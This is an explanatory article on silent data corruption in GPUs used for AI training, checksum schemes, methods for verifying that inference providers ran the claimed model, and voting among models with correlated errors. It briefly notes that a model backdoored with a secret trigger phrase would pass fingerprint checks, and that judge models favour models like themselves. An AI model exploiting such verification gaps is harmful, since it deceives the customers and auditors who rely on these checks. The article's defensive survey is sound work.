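Even frequent tests can miss a fault that appears only under particular conditions. Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each faulty GPU. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Their temperature, clock speed and memory error counts looked the same as those of healthy GPUs.

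Repeating a calculation on the same chip can reveal one of these faults if the answers vary, but a consistent error will show up only with a different chip or a different calculation. A 2026 paper from Stanford and Google, described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs*, found that existing tests rely on the assumption that a defect always turns the same inputs into the same wrong answer, which limits the defects they can detect.

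### What a faulty chip does to training

Training adjusts a model's billions of numbers, called weights, in many small steps. At each step, groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model, process different examples. Each group calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change for each weight. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change. A wrong gradient from one of 1,000 groups reaches every copy of the model, though averaging divides the error by 1,000.

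Averaging does not help if the faulty chip produces "not a number" (NaN), the value computers use for an undefined result, because any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. Meta warns that a single NaN can spread through a whole cluster and halt it. Engineers will at least notice the halt. But in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU and found that NaN and infinite values made up only 1.01% of silent corruptions, while the rest were ordinary-looking numbers.

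*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3, a large language model, on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, report that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. These figures are probably too low, because Meta's count would not include corruption that never stopped the job or that engineers never traced.

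Tracing silent corruption can take weeks. At ByteDance, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. The loss, a measure of the model's error that should fall during training, jumped in six of them. Because the jumps came at different steps, the engineers suspected the hardware. In another case, a GPU miscalculated while sorting data, and the program crashed later at a line that contained no mistake.

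### Healthy and faulty machines side by side

Ma and colleagues, from Harvard and Amazon, measured the effect directly. They obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn after tests revealed silent data corruption, and paired each with a healthy one. They fixed the order of every operation so that healthy machines produced bit-for-bit identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty machine.

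The researchers trained the same model on both machines of each pair and compared the results at three levels. To study individual parts of the model, they replaced the faulty machine's results with the correct ones after each part, so that errors could not build up. To study gradients, they copied the correct weights to the faulty machine after each training step. At the third level, they let the errors accumulate.

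At the first level, three of the 15 machines made no errors. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values from one type of layer were wrong. Errors often came in bursts, and some wrong values were hundreds of times too large. Even so, the gradient error never exceeded 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

When errors accumulated over 2,500 steps, the loss stayed nearly identical on all the machines, but the weights on the faulty ones drifted from the correct values. One machine made no error until step 450 and then drifted about as fast as most of the others. Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the rate at which the paths separate depends more on the training task than on the number of errors.

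Training can take a different path without producing a worse model. The researchers also trained a finished model, Mistral-7B, further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's about as often as they would if the training examples had been shuffled differently. On the science questions, the worst machine's model differed on 21.5% of answers, compared with 14.6% for a reshuffle, but it was slightly more accurate than the healthy model.

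Machine 6 was the exception. It scored 0% on two of the six sets, where the healthy machine scored 91% and 87%. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so the models had presumably stopped giving valid answers. On one of these sets, the loss had jumped near the end of training, which left no time to recover.

These results are reassuring about small errors, but they cover only machines that had failed a test, and faults that evade tests may behave differently. Checking for errors also changed how often they occurred. Machine 14 rarely erred when the researchers checked each part of the model, but erred at every step when they checked less often, probably because frequent checks reduced the load on the chips. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect on two GPUs at ByteDance.

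### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Much of the work in training and running a model is matrix multiplication. In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published a way to check it, based on the same principle as STAR's remainder codes.

To multiply

[[1, 2], [3, 4]] × [[5, 6], [7, 8]] = [[19, 22], [43, 50]],

the computer first adds a row to the left matrix containing the sum of each column, 4 and 6. It then adds a column to the right matrix containing the sum of each row, 11 and 15. Multiplying the enlarged matrices gives the normal product with checksums around it:

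| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The computer calculates the checksum as 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, without using 43 or 50. The checksum must equal 43 + 50.

Now suppose a flipped bit changes 50 to 58. Row 2 adds up to 101 instead of 93, and column 2 adds up to 80 instead of 72. Both sums are 8 too high, so the error is in the entry where row 2 and column 2 meet. The computer subtracts 8 from that entry to get 50 again, without repeating the multiplication.

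The method can fail if there are several errors. If the errors are +8 and −8 in the top row and −8 and +8 in the bottom row, every row and column still has the right sum, so the computer misses them. If all four entries are too high by 8, every sum is wrong by 16, so the computer detects the errors but cannot locate them.

For large matrices, the checksums add very little arithmetic. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and the enlarged matrices take n(n + 1)², which is 2n² + n more. For n = 2, that is 18 multiplications instead of 8, so the check adds more work than repeating the calculation. For n = 4,096, a typical size in a language model, it adds only 0.05%. Calculating and checking the sums also takes about 4n² additions, bringing the total to roughly 0.15%. A full repeat adds 100% and can reveal an error but not which result is correct.

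On real chips, the difference is smaller because a GPU can often multiply numbers faster than it can fetch them from memory, and the sums require it to read the matrices again.

### Why rounding forces a tolerance

The example uses whole numbers, so the sums match exactly, but AI training mostly uses numbers with limited precision. One common format, bfloat16, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258. The results differ by 2 even though both calculations follow the format's rules.

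A row's sum and its checksum add the same products in a different order, so they can differ on a healthy chip. The check therefore has to allow a tolerance. Ma and colleagues tested a version that checks only the rows and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds

k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖.

Here k is the number of products added to get each entry, and u is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format. ‖A‖ is the largest row total in matrix A, ignoring minus signs, and ‖B‖ is the same for B. In the example, k is 2 and the largest row totals are 7 and 15. For bfloat16, u is 1/128, so the tolerance is 2 × 7 × 15 / 128, or about 1.6. The check would detect the error of 8 but miss an error of 1.

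The tolerance widens as matrices grow. For k = 4,096, k × u is about 0.0005 in the more precise 32-bit format but 32 in bfloat16. Since no correct row can add up to more than ‖A‖ × ‖B‖, a bfloat16 tolerance of 32 times that amount would miss almost every error. A tolerance that is too tight causes false alarms, as it did on the F-16. Ma and colleagues got them on healthy machines when they ran the check in bfloat16 without adapting it.

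Even a low false alarm rate produces frequent alarms in a large cluster. If 10,000 GPUs each make 1,000 checks a second, and a check on a healthy GPU fails once in a billion times, the cluster gets a false alarm every 100 seconds. Engineers can use a tighter tolerance, despite the extra false alarms, if they repeat the suspect calculation before acting on an alarm.

When Ma and colleagues used the 32-bit format, the check frequently raised alarms on only one of the 15 faulty machines. They suggest that many errors were too small for it to detect, that the check reduced the load on the chips, or that the errors occurred outside matrix multiplication.

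ByteDance's data supports the last explanation. In 26% of its faulty GPUs, the first error appeared while the GPU was averaging, rescaling or rearranging numbers, none of which involves multiplying matrices. Errors can also depend on the number format. Four GPUs that failed at matrix multiplication gave correct results in bfloat16 but failed in at least one other format. The 32-bit test may therefore have used different circuits from those that caused the errors in bfloat16.

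### ATTNChecker and its successors

*ATTNChecker* (2024) applies checksums to attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. It looks for extreme values, which stand out even with a wide tolerance. Its developers trained four fairly small models, including BERT and GPT-2, and inserted infinite, NaN and very large values at random positions. It is usually cited as detecting and correcting all these errors while making training about 7% slower. That slowdown is far more than 0.15%, but still takes much less time than repeating the work.

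Catching every extreme error is useful because a single one can ruin a training run. But if Tung and colleagues' simulation is representative, only about one in 100 silent corruptions produces a NaN or infinite value. Including very large finite values would raise the share of extreme errors, but many errors would still be too small for ATTNChecker to target.

*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the tolerance by checking models that use 8-bit integers. It examines each product before the GPU rescales and rounds it, so any mismatch is an error.

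Extra checksums can also locate errors within a row. Suppose a second checksum counts the first entry once and the second entry twice. If an error changes the second entry from 50 to 58, the plain sum rises by 8 and the weighted sum by 16. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, which identifies the second entry as the wrong one. With enough checksums, this method can correct up to four errors in a row, and it recalculates when there are more. It is less useful for training, which rarely uses only whole numbers.

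SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues built for ByteDance, is the best-tested method of 2026. It compares chips with each other instead of checking their arithmetic. When a training run shows a suspicious symptom, SDCHunter splits the cluster into two halves and restarts both from a recent checkpoint with the same data. The chips perform every operation in a fixed order, so healthy halves should match exactly. SDCHunter compares short hashes of the values that pass between stages of the model in each half. If the hashes differ, it uses a third group of healthy machines to determine which half is faulty.

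Engineers then remove the suspect machines and resume training within an hour. Afterwards, SDCHunter compares the suspect group with a healthy one layer by layer to find the first wrong value and the GPU that produced it. The table compares SDCHunter with other methods.

| Method | Faulty GPUs found in production | Inserted errors found | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-Burn stress test | 20% | not tested | offline |
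| Manufacturer's hardware tools | 30% | not tested | offline |
| Watching the loss or gradient size | 25% | 16–17% | 0% |
| Limits on values used to update the weights | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3.9% |
| Copying out every intermediate value | 100% | 100% | over 1,000% |

SDCHunter's 91% is more informative than its 100% in the production column. All the percentages in that column are multiples of 2.5, which fits a total of 40 GPUs, the number that SDCHunter itself had found. If those are the same GPUs, the 100% doesn't show how many faulty GPUs it missed. SDCHunter also starts only after a symptom appears, so it would not investigate the machines in Ma and colleagues' study whose weights drifted while the loss looked normal.

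Copying out every intermediate value is the closest equivalent to a full log. Doing this made training a model with 50 billion weights more than 1,600 times slower, because the GPUs had to keep stopping to move data to other memory.

Meta combines both approaches. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), it uses checksums and replay to detect a suspicious step on its AMD GPUs, then has all the GPUs in the machine compare results in pairs. The faulty GPU is the one that disagrees with all the others, as in the Shuttle's votes. Meta automatically withdraws the machine. Meta reports that the check catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the manufacturer's tool.

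### AI chips in orbit

In space, radiation adds transient faults to those caused by defects and wear. Through Project Suncatcher, Google is studying whether to put AI computing on satellites, and in 2025 it tested its Trillium AI chips in a particle accelerator. Chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that the chips "survived without damage", according to a post quoted in NewsX's *TPUs Tested in Space-Like Conditions*.

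The chips' memory was reportedly the most sensitive part. It began to behave irregularly at a dose of about 2,000 rads, nearly three times the 750 rads expected over five years in orbit behind shielding. That margin is encouraging for accumulated damage, but an undamaged chip can still suffer single-event upsets, so a model in orbit would need checks for them from the first day.

NASA (2024) tested a smaller AI processor, EdgeCortix's SAKURA-I, which uses 10 to 12 watts. Engineers placed the card in a proton beam narrowed to roughly the size of the main chip. Embedded Computing Design's *EdgeCortix Inc.'s SAKURA-I AI Accelerator Demonstrates Radiation Resilience, Advancing AI-Driven Space Exploration* reports that the processor could tolerate radiation in Earth orbit and on the Moon. The narrow beam presumably missed most of the card's separate memory chips, so a complete system could do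 worse.

Checksums would have to handle more than single errors. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* cites beam experiments in which radiation corrupted whole rectangular blocks of a result. The simple row and column check would usually detect such a block but could not correct it, so the chip would have to repeat that part of the calculation.

There is little evidence from flight. The US start-up Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 GPU in November 2025 and reportedly used it to run and train small language models. This shows that the chip can work in orbit, but Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a model may seem normal while its chip makes errors. To measure the error rate, engineers would have to run the same calculation on the ground and compare the results. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with Planet Labs by early 2027,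 according to Inshorts' *Google's AI chips pass space radiation test*.

### What a matching checksum proves

A checksum tests only whether the chip correctly multiplied the matrices it received. Suppose the 4 in the first matrix had changed to 5 before the computer calculated the checksums. The second row of the product would then be 50 and 58, with the same wrong 58 in the same place as before. But the row's checksum would be 3 × 11 + 5 × 15 = 108, which equals 50 + 58, and every other check would pass too.

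The result would be the same if the 5 came from bad training data instead of a faulty chip. A model can give false or dangerous answers even when every multiplication is correct. A customer also can't tell from matching checksums which model a remote provider ran, because the provider could calculate valid checksums for a cheaper model.

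## Checking AI inference from short fingerprints

A company that sells access to a large AI model could save money by running a cheaper one. It could also quantize the advertised model (store its weights in fewer bits) or add hidden instructions to the customer's question. The customer receives only text, which may look much the same in each case.

Quality can also drop by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies offering the Kimi K2 model, in which some companies' versions matched a reference version by only 61% to 72% on rough measures of how the model used software tools. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks, which kept the most likely words from being chosen and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

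Anyone with the same weights can check an answer by running the model again. But repeating every request takes a lot of computation, and storing every internal value takes too much space. Instead, the provider can send a fingerprint, a short summary of its calculation much like the Shuttle's compare word, and the checker can rerun a sample of the requests.

Checking an answer takes less time than writing it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and goes through its weights again for each one. The checker already has the finished answer and can process all its tokens in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times as many tokens per second, while *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation.

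### TOPLOC: the 128 largest numbers

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, make a fingerprint from activations, the numbers that a model's layers calculate as they process text. The last layer of Llama 3.1-8B, one of the models they tested, produces 4,096 activations for each token. The method has four steps:

1. Once every 32 new tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest activations in the last layer, ignoring minus signs.
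2. It encodes their positions and values in 258 bytes and sends these with the answer.
3. The checker runs the claimed model on the prompt and answer together, and finds its own 128 largest activations at the same points.
4. It compares the two sets and accepts small differences.

The method uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. In a test with 2,000 prompts, Ong and colleagues compared each activation's exponent, which gives its rough size as a power of two. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations and 91.5% of all 4,096.

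Listing 128 positions and values would take 768 bytes. To save space, the provider sends a formula that gives the right value at each position. Suppose the two largest activations are 3 at position 1 and 5 at position 2. The line y = 2x + 1 passes through both points, so the provider sends only the numbers 2 and 1. If the checker also finds its largest activations at positions 1 and 2, the formula gives 3 and 5, the correct values. If another model has a large activation at position 4, the formula gives 9, which would match that activation only by luck.

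For 128 points, the formula is a polynomial with 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The calculation uses remainders to avoid rounding, so another two bytes hold the divisor.

The fingerprints take about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for all the last layer's activations. For 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each to the larger Llama 3.1-70B, the activations would fill 6.7 terabytes and the fingerprints at most 3.3 gigabytes.

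The checker rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where exponents match, it also compares the numbers' remaining digits and rejects the answer if they differ too much on average. The table shows the highest number of mismatches in any honest run and the lowest number in any dishonest run.

| What the provider ran | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The claimed model, on the same or different GPUs | at most 20 |
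| The claimed model, with the same or different attention software | at most 28 |
| The claimed model, told to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| The claimed model, told to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| The claimed model, told to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

The check also caught 16-bit calculations presented as 32-bit ones. Their exponents could match perfectly, but their other digits were far outside the limit. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed substitutions. This perfect score is partly due to their choosing the limits after looking at some of the same error figures, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough to be convincing for changes of this size.

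Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found little difference between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, and they expect slight changes to a model's weights or prompt to be hard to detect too. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC failed to detect quantization with its single set of limits.

### How many answers to check

The checker can choose its sample after the provider has sent the fingerprints. If the provider falsifies a fraction p of its answers, and a check always detects a false one, the chance of catching at least one in k checks is

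1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, applies this formula to a provider that falsifies one answer in 1,000. Checking 3,200 answers has a 96% chance of catching the provider, whether it has given a million answers or a billion. Sampling works much less well when cheating is rarer. If one answer in a million is false, 3,200 checks will miss the cheating 99.7% of the time.

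*INTELLECT-2* describes a real use of TOPLOC to check text generated on computers that the model's developers did not control. The computers' operators earned rewards for valid batches of text and received penalties for invalid ones. They didn't know which batches would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

### DiFR: checking the choice of words

A provider can pass TOPLOC with any answer, even one the claimed model did not write, by running that model over the text once and sending the resulting fingerprint. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, matching activations show only that the model would produce them when given that text.

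They argue that this trick saves a dishonest provider little computation, because it still has to run the right model. But running a model over finished text takes much less compute than generating the text, which is why these checks are practical. A provider could therefore let a small model write the answer and use the large one only for the fingerprint, a weakness that Ong and colleagues acknowledge. A provider that wants to change what customers read may not care about saving compute at all.

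Token-DiFR, one of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence, so a checker with the seed can repeat the choice. For example:

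| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| blue | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The provider should choose "blue". If it returns "red", the checker records a difference of 0.2. A rounding error of 0.001 could not have changed this choice, but it could change a choice between almost equal totals. The checker averages the differences over many tokens because a single difference is weak evidence.

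In the tests, over 98% of honest providers' tokens exactly matched the checker's. Token-DiFR distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The provider needs to send only its answer, but both sides must use the same seed. The customer or a neutral party should choose the seed, because a provider could otherwise try many seeds until it got an answer it liked.

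The second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations by combining them in random proportions that both sides know. It needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, and its fingerprints were 25% to 75% smaller than those of earlier methods for similar accuracy. In one of the harder tests, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. It is the better choice for detecting quantization quickly, but like TOPLOC, it does not check how the provider chose the words.

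Both methods depend on what the checker accepts as honest variation. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used software package differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main set of honest runs. Even without it, differences between GPU types could hide a small change in the setting that controls randomness. Checking on the same hardware and software as the provider solved this problem.

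A provider may also refuse to cooperate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes an audit based only on the text a customer receives. It also reports that, on earlier data, a simple text classifier detected quantization almost perfectly in a Llama model with 70 billion weights but did little better than guessing on one with 8 billion.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

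These methods need tolerances because even a rerun done honestly may not match the original. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had asked the same model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with randomness turned off. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

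The same request can produce different outputs because the number of requests a server processes together, called the batch size, varies with how busy the server is. Many engineers instead blame the timing of a GPU's parallel processors, since the order in which they finish could change the order of additions. But when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was the same every time.

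Batch size affects how a GPU divides its sums. With many requests, each processor may handle a whole sum and add the numbers in order. With few requests, the GPU may split a sum between processors to keep them all busy, then add their partial results. The rounded total can differ as a result, as it did for 256 + 1 + 1 in bfloat16. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may change too.

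The problem also occurs on CPUs. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested models that turn text into lists of numbers for search. Repeated runs gave identical results, but results from one software package differed slightly between two types of CPU.

Thinking Machines made the order of addition independent of batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 62% longer than the standard software, largely because some of the code was not yet optimised. The loss of about 20% that Cankaya cites for this approach was for matrix multiplication alone. He reports that the AI company DeepSeek claims very little slowdown with its own version.

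### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leaves the provider's software unchanged and records what determines the order of addition. When he kept the GPU type, software, number format and division of work between GPUs the same, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were a few models whose software let processors add numbers in whatever order they finished.

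The checker doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how several Nvidia GPUs round numbers. In one test, it exactly reproduced all 71 million values from an attention block, one of the repeated parts of a language model.

The provider can then send a cryptographic hash of the last layer's activations at the end of a long text. Changing one bit of the activations changes the hash, so the check needs no tolerance. This is the strictest of the 2026 methods, and it would detect small changes that TOPLOC accepts as rounding.

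The method is still far from routine use. The program has imitated only Nvidia GPUs and a fairly small model with 4 billion weights. It does not yet cover "mixture of experts" models, which activate only some of their weights for each token, though most leading models are of this type. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could check enough samples from even a very large provider, but this figure was calculated, not measured.

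### Two providers and a referee

A customer without the computing power to run the model even once can hire two providers and compare their results. If the results differ, a referee has to find out which is wrong without repeating the whole job. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed how to do this for ordinary programs, and *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) is a fuller version by the same authors.

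Suppose a job has 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576, and both providers start from the same state but finish with different ones. The referee asks each for a hash of its state halfway through. If the hashes match, the providers first diverged in the second half; if not, they first diverged in the first half. The referee then does the same for that half, and so on. The table shows this process for two providers whose states match up to step 700,000 and differ from step 700,001 onward.

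| Round | Compare states after step | Hashes | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | match | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | differ | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | match | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | differ | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,001 | differ | 1 |

After 20 rounds, one step remains. Both providers agree on the state before it, so the referee runs that step and sees whose result is right. With 32-byte hashes, the search requires exchanging only 20 × 2 × 32 = 1,280 bytes. A job twice as long would need one more round.

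*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to AI. The state of a model in training can be many gigabytes, and hashing it after every step would be slow, so each provider saves only a limited number of checkpoints. Each provider sends up to about 100 hashes at once instead of halving the disputed stretch, then reruns the part between the last match and the first mismatch with more closely spaced checkpoints. If each round divided the stretch by 100, finding the first disputed step among 2²⁰ would take four rounds.

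Saving more checkpoints reduces the work repeated in a dispute but takes more storage. For a model with 8 billion weights, 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes, and each provider repeats less than 6% of the job in a dispute. With 100 checkpoints, the storage grows to a few terabytes and the repeated work falls below 1.1%.

One training step is still a lot of work for the referee, so Verde narrows the dispute further to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The providers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. If they agree on an operation and its inputs but not on its output, the referee runs that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The same method works for inference.

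The guarantee holds only if at least one provider is honest. If both return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. If they return different wrong answers, the referee rejects one and accepts the other. A majority vote among three providers would need two honest ones, so the referee method needs fewer, but it protects no better than a vote when providers fail from a shared cause. Arun and colleagues warn that providers may collude, or fail together because they rent the same data centre.

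Honest providers' results also have to match bit for bit, or the referee could reject one for an ordinary rounding difference. Verde's software prevents these differences by making different GPUs add numbers in the same order. It made the 8-billion-weight model take 98% longer to run, so two providers together do about four times the work of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof would take at least 10,000 times the work of the original calculation. The software also works only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, which rules out training the largest models for now.

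All these methods are harder to use when a company keeps its weights secret. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records activations and their hashes at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The customer picks a block and recomputes it in a protected area of a processor. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a cryptographic proof for each layer to let an auditor check the calculation without learning the weights.

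### What a match says about the model

A matching fingerprint is evidence that the claimed model processed the claimed text, but like a matching checksum, it does not show that the answer is true or safe. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase would pass, because a faithful rerun of that model would misbehave the same way. Similarly, Verde can detect a provider that departs from the agreed training program, but not harmful examples in the agreed training data.

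A fingerprint also does not cover work that the provider does not report. Cankaya hopes to expose hidden requests through batch size, because an extra request can change how the others are rounded. But in his tests, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results. When the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference, so a hidden request would not have changed the numbers.

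A mismatch does not reveal its cause either. The provider may have cheated, updated its software without recording the change, or used a chip that miscalculates. To tell these apart, an investigator has to repeat the run under the original conditions. For an exact repeat, the provider has to keep:

- the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, and the answer
- the exact weights, in the number format used
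- the random seed and the settings for choosing tokens
- the type of GPU and how the work was divided between GPUs
- the versions of all software, including any custom code
- the batch size each time the model ran, with more detail if the server mixed reading prompts and writing answers
- the fingerprint

Checking an answer with TOPLOC requires only the prompt, answer, weights and fingerprint, because TOPLOC's tolerance covers differences in hardware and software. Checking a disputed training run also requires the starting weights, the training data in its original order and the saved checkpoints.

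Most of the data needed for checking takes little space. The weights are the largest item, at about 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights in 16-bit format, but one copy is enough for every request until the model changes. The prompts may be harder to keep, because they can contain private information and the provider has to store all of them until the checker has chosen its sample.

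## Voting among AI models

A matching fingerprint shows that a provider ran the right model, but that model can still give a wrong answer. To catch wrong answers, a customer can copy the Shuttle's method by asking several models the same question and taking the majority answer. The meaning of a disagreement depends on how the models differ.

### Copies, samples and different models

If every copy of a model has the same weights, random seed, hardware, software and batch size, all the copies should produce exactly the same text. A difference therefore points to a faulty chip or to a difference in how the copies ran. As with the Shuttle's four identical computers, comparing the copies doesn't reveal an error they all share, such as something false the model learned in training.

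If each copy of a model runs with a different seed, the answers are repeated samples from the same model. Disagreement among them is a useful warning that the model assigns substantial probability to more than one answer. A vote selects the answer the model gives most often. As with unreliable computers, voting lowers accuracy if each answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured shared errors in rough numerical estimates from 15 models. Samples from one model varied almost independently around that model's average for a question, but the average was often wrong. If the true number is 1,000 and a model's estimates scatter around 3,000, averaging 100 of them gives about 3,000. Switching models gave only limited help because the average errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.65, even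 when measured with methods that limit the influence of extreme questions.

Samples can also be less independent than they appear. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable links between a model's errors on different questions when the model drew each answer independently. Links appeared when all the questions in one run shared a seed or worked examples in the prompt.

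If two models disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement does not show which. Agreement is harder to interpret because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, companies train on overlapping public text, often start from the same base models and test against the same benchmarks.

Rewording a question and comparing the answers does not catch every error. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared answers to the same questions in English and other languages. The answers matched in 11,401 pairs, but in 225 of those pairs both answers were wrong, and a check that only looks for disagreement would miss them.

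### Deciding whether two answers match

The Shuttle's computers could compare numbers bit by bit, but language models can word a correct answer in many ways. In Thinking Machines' test, one model gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as both "Queens, New York" and "New York City". Queens is part of the city, so both are right, but a program that compares characters would report a disagreement. Before a vote on free text, something, usually another language model acting as a judge, has to group the answers by meaning.

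The judge can hide a correct majority by separating answers that mean the same thing, or create a false majority by grouping answers that differ. For example, it might group "fire the thruster for 40 milliseconds" with "do not fire the thruster for 40 milliseconds" because they share most of their words. Its matches can also be inconsistent. It might match "Queens" with "New York" and "New York" with "Manhattan", although Queens and Manhattan are different places, so the result may depend on which pair it compares first.

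A program can misread even the letter chosen in a multiple-choice answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. The first program Chen used misread wordy answers and got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points. For free-text science questions, Chen used five judge models. Their agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

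A model that judges whether answers are correct can also favour models like itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, marked against known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

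### How often models make the same mistake

In the largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
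| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

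Even unrelated models may choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten sets of tests. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong options attracted answers. The pairs still shared more errors than this baseline predicted.

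They also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They compressed two models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions together and measured how much space this saved, after correcting for which characters the models used. Shared errors averaged 0.17 for the pairs rated most alike and 0.09 for the pairs rated most different, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The relationship was fairly weak, but it appeared in all ten sets of tests.

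Errors that models share affect a vote in the same way whether they come from the models' training or from a misleading question. Eckhardt and Lee's argument about hard inputs applies to models as it did to programmers.

Goel and colleagues used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly should agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them if their mistakes are independent. If they agree on 91%, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

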